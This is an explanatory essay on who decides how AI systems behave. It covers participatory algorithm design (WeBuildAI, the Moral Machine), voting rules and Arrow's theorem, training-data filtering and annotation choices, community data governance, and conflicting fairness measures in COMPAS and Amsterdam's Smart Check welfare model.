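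For each donation, every participant's model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda count combines the rankings. Suppose a charity employee, a food pantry worker and a volunteer driver are deciding between a nearby church, a school across town and a distant shelter. With three options, each voter's first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none.

| Voter | Church | School | Shelter |
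|---|---|---|---|
| Charity employee | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Pantry worker | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteer driver | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **3** | **4** | **2** |

Each option is one voter's favourite, so a vote on first choices alone would tie. The school wins under the Borda count because nobody ranked it last.

The project did not count all votes equally. All but one of the participants thought influence should depend on a group's role. On average, they gave 46 percent of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. If the three voters in the table are given their groups' weights, the church gets 2 × 46 + 0 × 24 + 1 × 19 = 111 points and the school gets 108. The food now goes to the church, although nobody has changed their vote. Participants gave staff the most weight mainly because staff knew the whole operation,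 but this left the most power with the charity, which already had it.

*WeBuildAI* reports that, in a simulation using 1,760 past donations, the algorithm spread the food more evenly than the dispatchers had. The Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same and 100 when one recipient gets everything, fell from 68 to 42. More food went to poorer neighbourhoods, and the median trip became slightly shorter, falling from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results suggest that the dispatchers' habits had been neither particularly fair nor particularly efficient, though the simulation could not show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

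### Whether answers like these amount to a contract

A contract requires people to know what they are agreeing to. Visitors to the Moral Machine did not know their answers would be used to automate decisions, because the site was built to study how people judge dilemmas and the idea of automation came later. Noothigattu and colleagues admit that visitors may have been poorly informed or hasty, but expect much of the resulting noise to cancel out across so many people. Random errors do cancel out, but an error caused by the question itself remains because it pushes everyone in the same direction.

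Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine contained such an error. It made people choose whom to kill and never let them say that the car should treat both groups equally. They put similar questions to 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, and gave about half of them that option. When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7 percent chose to save women, but 97.9 percent of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Bigman and Gray also considered what would have happened if the website had made people choose between black and white victims. The answers might have revealed racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted racist cars.

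The Moral Machine team replied in the same issue of Nature. According to Fleischfresser's *How morally egalitarian are we?*, they objected that "treat equally" sounds nicer than "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", though both describe the same policy. This objection has some force, but Bigman and Gray had run another study in which the equal option explicitly mentioned killing, and 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore gender.

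The team also published new data from their own site. After the 13 dilemmas, visitors could adjust a slider for each factor, with the middle position meaning equal treatment. They still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people obeying the law, but on sex, fitness and social status they leaned towards equal treatment. Each slider started where the visitor's earlier choices had put it, which probably made unequal answers more likely. Both sides' evidence therefore supports ignoring sex, fitness and status, while the dispute over age is unresolved. A system trained on the original forced choices would have given weight to features that most people, when asked directly, want a car to ignore.

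Other critics doubt that any survey could do this job. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to using the data as a benchmark for ethical AI, because that treats survey results as a substitute for moral facts. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) points out that leaving race out of the scenarios was an ethical choice that the designers made before anyone voted. It adds that Noothigattu and colleagues call their system's decisions "credible" without showing that they are ethical. Rahwan could reply that a social contract rests on agreement and does not need to discover moral facts, but then it matters more whether people have really agreed.

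The Pittsburgh project did better here, since its participants spent hours examining their views, but the method still influenced their answers. One of the charity's staff gave more weight to poverty and income when she wrote rules, but to travel time when she compared pairs, a task that reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model based on her comparisons because she found it more realistic. A manager at a recipient organisation instead kept his own rules, which predicted 76 percent of his answers, over a learned model that predicted 90 percent, because he thought policy should follow from principles. Selecting the model by predictive accuracy alone would have overruled him.

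### Who counts as society

Rahwan writes of "society" as a whole, but both projects drew on particular groups of people. The Moral Machine's visitors were self-selected and needed internet access, though the cars they voted on could hit anyone. Awad and colleagues note that the results match known cultural and economic differences between countries, which is some evidence that the data are meaningful but does not make the visitors representative. The number of respondents per country in their comparison ranged from 101 to 448,125, so counting every visitor equally would give the largest national group over 4,000 times the influence of the smallest. Counting every country equally would instead give each respondent in the smallest group far more influence than each one in the largest. Rahwan does not say in the paper which method would be right, or whether a car should follow different ethical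 rules in different countries.

In Pittsburgh, the people who eat the food did not take part. Lee and colleagues explained that these clients rarely know how the food reaches them and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke on their behalf. All but one of the participants were white, and 14 of the 16 who answered a survey had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers planned to include clients in later work. Their algorithm favoured poorer areas, so the clients may have benefited without a vote, but they had no way to say so or ask for something else.

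### Arrow's theorem and the choice of a voting rule

Even the right voters, after careful thought, need a method for combining their views. Majority voting on pairs can go round in a circle. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the difficulty is general. With three or more options, no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting all of these conditions:

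- If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- Whether the group prefers A to B depends only on how its members rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always prevails.

The Borda count breaks the condition about pairs, as an example from Noothigattu and colleagues shows. Half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With one voter from each half, x wins with six points to five for y. If u and v drop out, y beats x by three points to two, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y. In Pittsburgh, two pantries closing for the day could in principle change which of the other pantries received the food.

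The system that averages everyone's weights avoids this problem because it gives each option a single score that stays the same when other options are removed. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that almost any common voting rule would then pick the same winner. But the averaging has already settled people's disagreements by treating the strength of one person's preferences as comparable with another's, even though rankings alone don't show how they compare. People who answer consistently get larger weights in this model than people who waver, and so have more influence on the average.

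Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its share of voters. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) examines this problem, drawing on research into strategic voting and the protection of minorities. Suppose three quarters of voters care only about one feature and the rest care equally strongly about only another. If the options differ in all directions equally often, the minority gets its way in about 20 percent of disputes, despite making up 25 percent of voters. Under a simple majority vote, it would lose every dispute. Voters might also exaggerate their preferences to pull the average their way. Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely to help voters in their system, where each person's model votes on many decisions that the person cannot foresee, but they had not tested this in practice.

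The same issues arise for chatbots, including when companies ask the public how chatbots should behave. A Borda score is the number of times an option beats another in the voters' rankings. So a developer that pools people's comparisons of chatbot answers and favours the answers that win most often is in effect holding a Borda count, perhaps without realising it. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using Borda voting on purpose, for AI systems assembled from parts that different groups have built. Each group's model would rank the options, and votes could be weighted by how much each group had contributed. That weighting would give more influence to people who can build models, who are not necessarily the people affected. The idea remains a suggestion, since the researchers assembled and ran their own systems centrally.

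Collective decisions are still possible under Arrow's theorem, but whoever picks the voting rule also decides which kind of unfairness or inconsistency to accept. In Pittsburgh, the researchers chose the Borda count. Participants generally liked it, but some struggled to think of alternatives when asked.

### Who enforces the contract

In Hobbes's social contract, a ruler with an army enforces the terms. Rahwan devotes one sentence to the equivalent for algorithms, saying that society-in-the-loop requires government regulation and industry standards, with corresponding oversight. His auditors and monitoring programs could discover that a news filter had become more biased than people had agreed to accept, but the paper does not say who could then order the company to fix it, or what would happen if the company refused. It also does not say who convenes the negotiation or what happens if the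 parties fail to agree.

The Pittsburgh algorithm shows how much this matters even in a small, friendly setting. It gives a dispatcher its twelve highest-ranked recipients, and the dispatcher makes the final decision. Participants liked this because a dispatcher may know things the algorithm does not, such as which organisation loves peaches. But it also means that their votes bind no one, even though they helped design the algorithm and were involved earlier than in most projects. One volunteer noticed that the staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most, including poverty and access to food. She could only hope that they would look at the other groups' rankings on the screen and reconsider.

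Rahwan's example of defeat devices shows what an enforceable agreement looks like. When carmakers used these devices to cheat on emissions tests, the law already limited pollution, and public agencies could punish companies that broke the limits. For a biased news filter, someone would first have to set a limit on bias and then give an agency the power to enforce it.

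## Who decides what goes into the training data and whose labels count?

Developers and their suppliers make nearly all the decisions about training data, usually before anyone outside has seen the system. Part of the work is data curation, which means selecting, filtering, weighting and documenting the text a model will learn from. The rest is annotation, in which people label or rate text and developers use their answers to train or test a model. Mistakes at this stage can be hard to undo. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI discovered a bug in GPT-3's data filter only after training had finished, and did not retrain the model because of the cost.

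### Choosing and weighting the sources

Many developers get their text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Taking text from the whole web gives more weight to people who publish a lot there. Dodge and colleagues studied C4, a cleaned-up version of one month of Common Crawl that Google researchers built to train a model. In a sample of 175,000 web addresses, 51.3 percent led to servers in the United States. For every 1,000 addresses on US servers, there were 34 in India and fewer than one in Nigeria, though both countries have tens of millions of English speakers. Some sites use servers abroad, so these figures only roughly indicate where the writers live.

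Developers often add sources they consider especially good, such as Wikipedia, books and news. One widely copied collection consists of pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1 percent of the websites in a public replica supplied 75 percent of its documents. Developers also decide how often a model sees each source in training. The Reddit-linked pages made up about 4 percent of the text OpenAI had collected for GPT-3, but OpenAI gave them 22 percent of the training mix. Reddit's users, 71 percent of whom were men in 2016, therefore had some influence over GPT-3 without knowing they were choosing training data.

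The BLOOM project involved outsiders at this first step by holding hackathons in which groups of language-technology researchers listed websites worth collecting (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025, *What Are They Filtering Out?*). Few other developers have done anything similar, although the OECD wants companies to involve stakeholders in curating datasets.

### Filtering by forbidden words

The simplest way to filter web text is a blocklist. C4's makers removed every page that contained any word on a list of obscene and offensive terms, which cut the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million. The list came from the stock-image company Shutterstock and was originally meant to stop a search engine from suggesting rude words.

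Dodge and colleagues examined a sample of 100,000 pages that the blocklist had removed. Only 31 percent belonged to clusters that were largely sexual, and others dealt with medicine, law or politics. Of the deleted pages they checked that mentioned the word "gay", 36 percent were neither sexual nor offensive. They also used a statistical model, trained on 60 million tweets, to estimate the dialect of each page. The blocklist had removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2 percent of those in English associated with white Americans.

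A later paper, *Data Caricatures* (2025), makes the 42 percent figure less certain. Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American English to check texts from C4 that the same statistical model had assigned to the dialect. At every level of confidence, the speakers found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts. Many of the texts were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The figure therefore describes pages that the model associated with Black Americans, who may not have written many of them. The direction of the finding still holds, because Deas and colleagues also tracked grammatical features such as "he at home" for "he is at home", and the blocklist had made all of them rarer.

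The three speakers also found that the blocklist had removed many texts that reinforced stereotypes, as its makers intended, but their judgments of individual texts agreed no more often than chance would predict. All three spoke the dialect and had studied linguistics. If a developer had hired one of them to speak for the community, its filter would have depended on which one it hired.

Other datasets have borrowed lists too. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a multilingual web dataset whose makers identified adult pages with a blocklist of about 3.7 million entries. Such lists are usually used to control internet access in schools, and one man, Fabrice Prigent, updates this list two or three times a week. Neither he nor the schools had to decide what a language model should learn, which is a different question from what a school should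 block.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) found in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* that the C4 blocklist still flagged mentions of transgender people disproportionately. They compared four filters on sentences that at least one of the four had flagged. The blocklist had flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences mentioning transgender people, compared with 48.5 percent of those mentioning people who are not transgender. A second list, made up of slurs, flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of others. The researchers also tested guardrails from Meta, Alibaba and a research group, which are separate models that screen what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. All three flagged mentions of transgender people and women more often, so text that gets past the filter may still be flagged when someone uses the finished product.

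Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters had flagged. This probably overstates how often the filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students wanted to remove 41 sentences because they treated sex workers as goods for sale, but to keep 22 similar ones because deleting them would make sex workers invisible. Both concerns are reasonable, and two students can hardly decide for sex workers which matters more.

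### Filtering by quality

A quality filter is a program that scores each page so that the developer can keep the high-scoring ones. OpenAI made GPT-3's filter by training it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit from random web pages. The filter then gave higher scores to pages that resembled the first group. OpenAI's researchers thus made a value judgment about which writing was exemplary, and the filter applied it to billions of words.

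Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter from OpenAI's description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas got higher scores. Individually, these effects were modest. Doubling the value of local homes raised a school's average score by about 1 percentage point, as did a 14-point increase in the urban share of the population. Together, the social factors explained 14 percent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had larger effects. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food.

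These preferences are harder to defend because the filter did not pick out writing that was better in other ways. It gave unreliable news sites much the same scores as reliable ones, and it gave low scores to many plays and poems that had won Pulitzer Prizes.

Newer filters have similar effects. Deas and colleagues tested 16 automated filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove text classed as African American English than text classed as white mainstream English, though they used the same error-prone model to identify the dialect. By this measure, only 0.0009 percent of documents in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, were in African American English, compared with 0.18 percent in a lightly filtered collection. FineWeb-Edu's makers used a version of Meta's Llama 3 to grade pages for educational value, then trained a filter on those grades. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025)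 similarly used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to mark individual lines as good or bad. A small model trained on the cleaned text did as well as one trained on the original text, or slightly better, with less data. But the paper acknowledges that GPT-4o mini's own training biases its labels. One company's earlier decisions about data can therefore influence another company's model without anyone at either company discussing it.

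Developers often choose between data filters by training a model on the text each one keeps and comparing test scores. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites DataComp for Language Models, an open dataset whose makers chose a filter because it raised scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of exam questions. Since exams contain hardly any African American English, a filter can remove the dialect without lowering the score. The people who write the exams therefore influence whose language a model learns, probably without meaning to.

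Filters differ in whom they exclude. Stranisci and Hardmeier measured how often seven filters removed mentions of named people from samples of Common Crawl. The C4 blocklist removed more mentions of Western women (4.2 percent) than of Western men (2.3 percent). A quality filter based on similarity to Reddit-linked pages removed more mentions of Western men (44.6 percent) than of Western women (33.1 percent).

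Not every community simply wants more of its language in the data. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English, even though such users also suffer when a chatbot fails to understand them. Text that a company collects without a community's consent can also expose private matters or teach a model a caricature. A developer would have to ask people which of these concerns they care about most, because it could not work that out from a word count.

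Outsiders can check these choices only if developers disclose them. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports and found no mention of filtering harmful content in some of them, including those for GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. All the audits described here used public datasets or copies of published methods, so they provide little evidence about the private data behind leading commercial models.

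### Writing the questions

Someone has to write the questions before annotators can rate anything. Google researchers wrote them for the safety ratings in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In the more detailed part of the dataset, American raters answered 16 questions about each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers counted a rater as having called a conversation unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to any question about it.

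The questions covered incitement to hatred and serious physical harm, but also misinformation, political controversy and the promotion of brands or celebrities. A rater who saw nothing wrong with the chatbot taking up a controversial topic, but truthfully reported that it had, would still have voted "unsafe", because the people who wrote the questions had already decided that political controversy was a safety problem.

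*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, gave participants no instructions on what made an answer good. They talked to chatbots about topics of their own choice and rated the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". These ratings reflect people's own standards but are harder to compare, because two people may mean different things by the same position on the slider. Developers who want a model to behave consistently have a reason to write detailed rules, as Meta did for its chatbots, but the more detailed the rules, the less the annotators' own values affect the result.

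### Choosing the annotators

When the instructions leave room for judgment, labels depend partly on who the annotators are. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues had 641 Americans rate the same 15 social media posts. Annotators who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call anti-Black posts racist (correlation −0.57). Conservative annotators tended to find harmless posts in African American English more offensive than others did. The annotators' race made less difference. On a five-point scale of offensiveness, Black annotators' ratings of the anti-Black posts averaged 3.85 and white annotators' 3.59. A second study, with 571 posts and six annotators for each, again linked racist beliefs to milder ratings of anti-Black posts. A company that balanced its annotators only by race could still get a one-sided set of opinions.

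The DICES dataset allows a comparison between safety labels from the public and from company experts. Most annotation projects use three to five raters per item, but here 123 people rated all 350 conversations, and the researchers kept the 104 whose work seemed careful. The majority of these raters disagreed with Google's in-house safety experts on 34 percent of the conversations. In 30 percent, the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4 percent the reverse was true. The experts may have spotted dangers that lay people missed, or may have applied company policy more strictly than the public would want. We can't tell which from the percentages, so using only the experts' labels means deciding that their standard is the right one.

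For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who rated 21 models in 8,011 conversations in late 2023. The models' rankings depended on who rated them. One model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, while one of Meta's ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. All the participants spoke English and worked through an online platform, and most regions included only a few countries, so these results do not show what Africans or Asians in general prefer.

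Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses a model for everyone. When only men chose, the other participants tended to end up with a model they liked less. In the American data, a panel of 100 white people chose better for the population as a whole than a representative panel of 100, but worse for people who were not white. A company that looked only at average satisfaction could therefore judge the all-white panel better. Even the most popular model came first in only 45 percent of the comparisons in which Americans saw it, usually alongside three others.

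### Merging ten answers into one

Developers usually combine several ratings into a single label, most often by majority vote. Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's joke about deaf people. The seven hearing raters call it harmless, and the three deaf raters call it harmful. The label becomes "harmless", with no record that every deaf rater objected, and the model learns what it would have learned if all ten had agreed.

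Hiring more raters does not help if the proportions stay the same, because 300 raters who object are outvoted by 700 just as 3 are by 7. Small panels make things worse. If a group makes up 13 percent of the annotators, as Black annotators did in the larger study by Sap and colleagues, about half of randomly drawn panels of five will include none of its members, and fewer than 2 in 100 will have a majority from the group. A majority of outsiders can also make the opposite mistake and label a group's ordinary way of speaking as offensive.

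One alternative is to keep all the ratings and train the model to predict how raters divide. The joke would then get the label "30 percent harmful". Aroyo and colleagues published their data in this form, along with each rater's age group, gender and ethnicity. These details matter because the 30 percent could be all three of the deaf raters, or three raters who misread the question. The figure is the share of raters who found the joke harmful and shouldn't be read as a 30 percent chance that it is, since the raters may all be certain and still disagree. Someone still has to decide how many objections, and from whom, are enough to stop the chatbot from telling the joke.

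In *Jury Learning* (2022), Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a way to make the decision about whose labels count visible. Their system learns to predict how each annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. The developer specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system selects annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and combines them into a verdict. If every deaf member voted to reject a joke and every hearing member voted to pass it, a jury with three deaf and nine hearing members would pass it, and one with seven deaf and five hearing members would reject it. When Gordon and colleagues asked people who work in content moderation to design juries, the juries these people designed changed 14 percent of the outcomes.

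A developer that uses this method has to state whose judgment it relies on, and others can criticise its choice. But the developer still picks the jury, and the jurors' votes, like those in the Moral Machine system, are only predictions based on people's earlier answers. These predictions are likely to be least accurate for groups with few annotators in the data, which are often the groups a developer would want to protect by adding them to a jury.

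### Data that communities control

Some communities have collected their own data so that they can decide how others use it. In 2018 Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that belongs to the tribes of New Zealand's far north, asked speakers of Māori to record themselves reading sentences aloud. About 2,500 people produced some 310 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to build speech recognition for the language but did not release them openly. The community has had binding power over the data from the start. Under Te Hiku's licence, which is based on the Māori idea of guardianship, outsiders need permission to use the recordings, and their projects are supposed to benefit Māori.

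The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, set out similar aims for Indigenous data in general:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data.
- **Authority to control:** they should be able to govern data about their people, lands and cultures.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data should show how this supports Indigenous self-determination.
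- **Ethics:** the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples should come first at every stage.

The principles are not binding, so a community needs a licence, contract or law to enforce them. A licence protects only the data it covers. OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper can also transcribe Māori, because OpenAI trained it on audio from the web. A community also needs a body that can say yes or no on its behalf. Speakers of African American English lack one, unlike the tribes behind Te Hiku.

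Masakhane, a network of researchers and volunteers working on African languages, puts more emphasis on who does the work. As Dodge and colleagues note, Masakhane wants research on a language to include people from the countries where that language is spoken. By 2020 its members had produced translation benchmarks for more than 30 languages, and some contributors had no formal training in the field. Masakhane has published much of its work openly, which helps other African researchers but gives up the control that Te Hiku keeps.

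### What data workers can decide

Annotators affect a model more directly than almost anyone else outside the developer's team, so some companies describe annotation as participation. Bondre, writing for a research institute at the Technical University of Munich, calls this a form of participation washing, because data labelling often relies on underpaid workers, many of them in poorer countries. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyans who labelled graphic text for OpenAI through a contractor took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.

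Better pay would make this work fairer, but it would not give annotators a say in decisions. Members of a citizens' assembly may also be paid, but they can debate the question in front of them, whereas annotators follow instructions they did not write. A DICES rater who thought political controversy did not belong in a safety test could not remove the question. Annotators would take part in the decision if, for example, they could propose changes to the rules and the developer had to respond to their proposals. They would have binding power if new rules required their approval.

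Organisers of projects that do aim for participation can have trouble fitting what participants tell them into the structured formats that machine learning requires. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) found this in interviews with 18 such organisers for *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*. A participant might explain that a word is an insult from a stranger and a greeting from a friend, but a spreadsheet with columns for "safe" and "unsafe" cannot record that difference.

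Kirk and colleagues gave their participants more freedom than most annotators have by asking them to describe in their own words how an AI should behave. They paid participants £9 an hour but still call this participation "thin", because people who provide such feedback do not usually share in the profits from it. The data are public, but no developer has to use them.

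## Who decides which biases are acceptable?

However carefully a developer chooses its data and annotators, its system will usually make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. The developer can try to equalise the mistakes, but "equal" can be defined in several ways. A system can rarely meet every definition at once, so whoever chooses the definition also decides which inequalities remain.

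### Why the measures conflict

COMPAS is a program from the company Northpointe that scores American criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, since about the same share of black and white defendants with that rating went on to reoffend. Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explained why with an equation:

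**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

- **p**, the prevalence, is the share of a group that has the trait the system looks for, such as reoffending within two years.
- **PPV**, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who really have the trait.
- **FNR**, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the trait whom the system misses.
- **FPR**, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the trait whom the system flags anyway.

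Suppose a system checks 1,000 people in each of two groups, with a PPV of 80 percent and an FNR of 20 percent in both. Half of group A has the trait, compared with a fifth of group B. In group A, the system finds 400 of the 500 people with the trait. Since those 400 make up 80 percent of its flags, it has flagged 500 people, 100 of them wrongly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 500 | 200 |
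| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People without the trait | 500 | 800 |
| **False positive rate** | **20%** | **5%** |

A person without the trait is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The developer could cut group A's wrong-flag rate to 5 percent and keep its flags equally reliable, but the system would then find only 100 of the 500 people there who have the trait. The developer could instead flag more people in group B until its wrong-flag rate reached 20 percent. Group B would then have 160 wrong flags and 160 correct ones, so a flag would be right 80 percent of the time in group A but only half the time in group B.

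The conflict disappears if the trait is equally common in both groups or if the system never flags anyone wrongly. Neither was true of COMPAS. Among the 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, whose records Chouldechova analysed, 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white ones were recorded as reoffending. If police arrest black residents more often for the same behaviour, part of this difference comes from policing.

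Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that score people. If a given score means the same probability of reoffending in both groups, then the groups' average scores must differ among people who reoffend, among people who don't, or among both, unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or prediction is perfect.

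The mathematics rules out some combinations but doesn't determine which of the others to choose. That choice depends partly on what happens to the people who are flagged. As Chouldechova notes, some risk scores lead to longer sentences, but others direct offenders to support, and wrongly flagging someone does much less harm if the result is an offer of help.

### What the public prefers

One way to choose a measure is to ask people which they find fairest. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) traces such experiments back to at least 1984, when Yaari and Bar-Hillel showed people different ways of dividing resources and asked which was most just.

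For *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), Saxena and colleagues ran two online experiments in which participants judged ways of dividing loan money between two applicants with different repayment rates. A lender could split the money equally, give it all to the applicant with the higher rate, or divide it in proportion to the rates, so that someone who repays 60 percent of the time gets twice as much as someone who repays 30 percent. Participants tended to prefer the proportional split. In the second experiment, they also learned the applicants' race, and their answers showed some support for affirmative action. Participants rated the splits without seeing the fairness definitions behind them, so the researchers had to infer which definition people favoured.

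Srivastava, Heidari and Krause reached a different result in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019). They showed workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, pairs of imaginary prediction models and asked which one discriminated more. Each answer determined the next pair, which let the researchers narrow down which definition of fairness best fitted each person's choices. The best match was usually demographic parity, also called statistical parity, under which a system flags the same share of every group. This held for predicting both crime and skin cancer, and still held after the researchers explained the alternatives.

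Chouldechova had set statistical parity aside because she found it hard to justify for predicting reoffending. In the example above, flagging 350 people in each group would satisfy it, but at least 150 of the flags in group B would be wrong, because only 200 people there have the trait. The participants may not have noticed these errors. They may also have cared more about them than the experiment could show, because it did not test how their views change when one model is more accurate than the other. The researchers also assumed that at least one of the definitions represents what people think, so a participant who rejected all of them would still have been matched to one.

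The answer was the same in both settings of the second study, so these preferences were stable in some respects. But participants in the two studies favoured different principles for different tasks, and information about race affected the answers in the first. A developer would therefore have to ask what people consider fair for each new product rather than rely on a general definition, and preferably ask the people the product will be used to judge. Neither study's participants were recruited because they had been through such a decision.

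### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam did consult such people. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project, and their account appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a program to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had been doing by hand. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, yet more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. Officials wanted fewer investigations and less bias. They also knew the risks, because the Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud after using an algorithm in its childcare benefits system. The government resigned over that scandal in 2021.

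Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and any earlier benefits, and flagged those that scored above 0.56. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, though they knew other characteristics might correlate with them.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of how the first version treated people with and without Dutch nationality:

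| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Flags, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

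The model looks biased against foreigners on the first three measures and against Dutch people on the fourth. The city chose the false positive share because needless investigations hurt people, and it wanted to spread that burden evenly. It argued that the false discovery rate was mainly about efficiency. That is a reasonable view, but so is the view that a flag should be equally likely to be right whoever receives it.

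By the city's measure, the first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, who had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the past cases used to train it. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave those of Western applicants more weight and those of non-Western applicants less. It did the reverse among cases with nothing to investigate. The retrained model was therefore less likely to flag people for characteristics common among non-Western applicants, and the two groups' false positive shares became almost equal. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, and full-time parents, whom the model already wrongly flagged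 more often than other people, fared worse than before. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, but Chouldechova's equation shows only that the groups can't be equal on every measure at once. A more accurate model could still narrow several gaps together.

### What the welfare recipients said

In autumn 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that represents welfare recipients and includes recipients, advocates and others. Staff came back for two more meetings, and the Council's comments led them to use fewer characteristics and to leave out age. But in March 2022, two months before the city tested the first model, the Council wrote that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". Only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so the Council considered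 it disproportionate to run an algorithm on everyone.

The city was asking how to make the model fair, and the Council answered that the city should not use one. Under the city's rules, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Vaststellen van de Verordening op de Participatieraad* (2015), the Council could give advice whether or not it was asked, and the city's executive had to weigh that advice expressly. The executive did not have to follow it, so this early consultation changed the design but could not stop the project.

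A consultant who managed the pilot thought the Council would never have agreed, because its members were too emotional about the benefits system. Even if that is true, it is a poor reason to discount people who know what a home visit is like. Other bodies the city consulted, including its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, approved the project. Open Research Amsterdam, a city platform, later listed Smart Check as an example of citizen participation. The entry comes close to participation washing, because it credited the Council with "valuable input" without mentioning that the Council had asked the city to stop.

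Elected politicians had even less influence at this stage. City council members learned of Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing them rather than asking for their approval. She later said that the many protocols had obscured political questions such as "What is bias?"

### The pilot and its end

Smart Check screened nearly 1,600 real applications in mid-2023. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register gives April to July. The bias had reversed. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

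More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while in practice caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people, so the model predicted far too many problems. A higher cutoff would have reduced the flags, but it would not explain why the bias had changed direction. Lighthouse Reports had to rely on totals the city calculated for it, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

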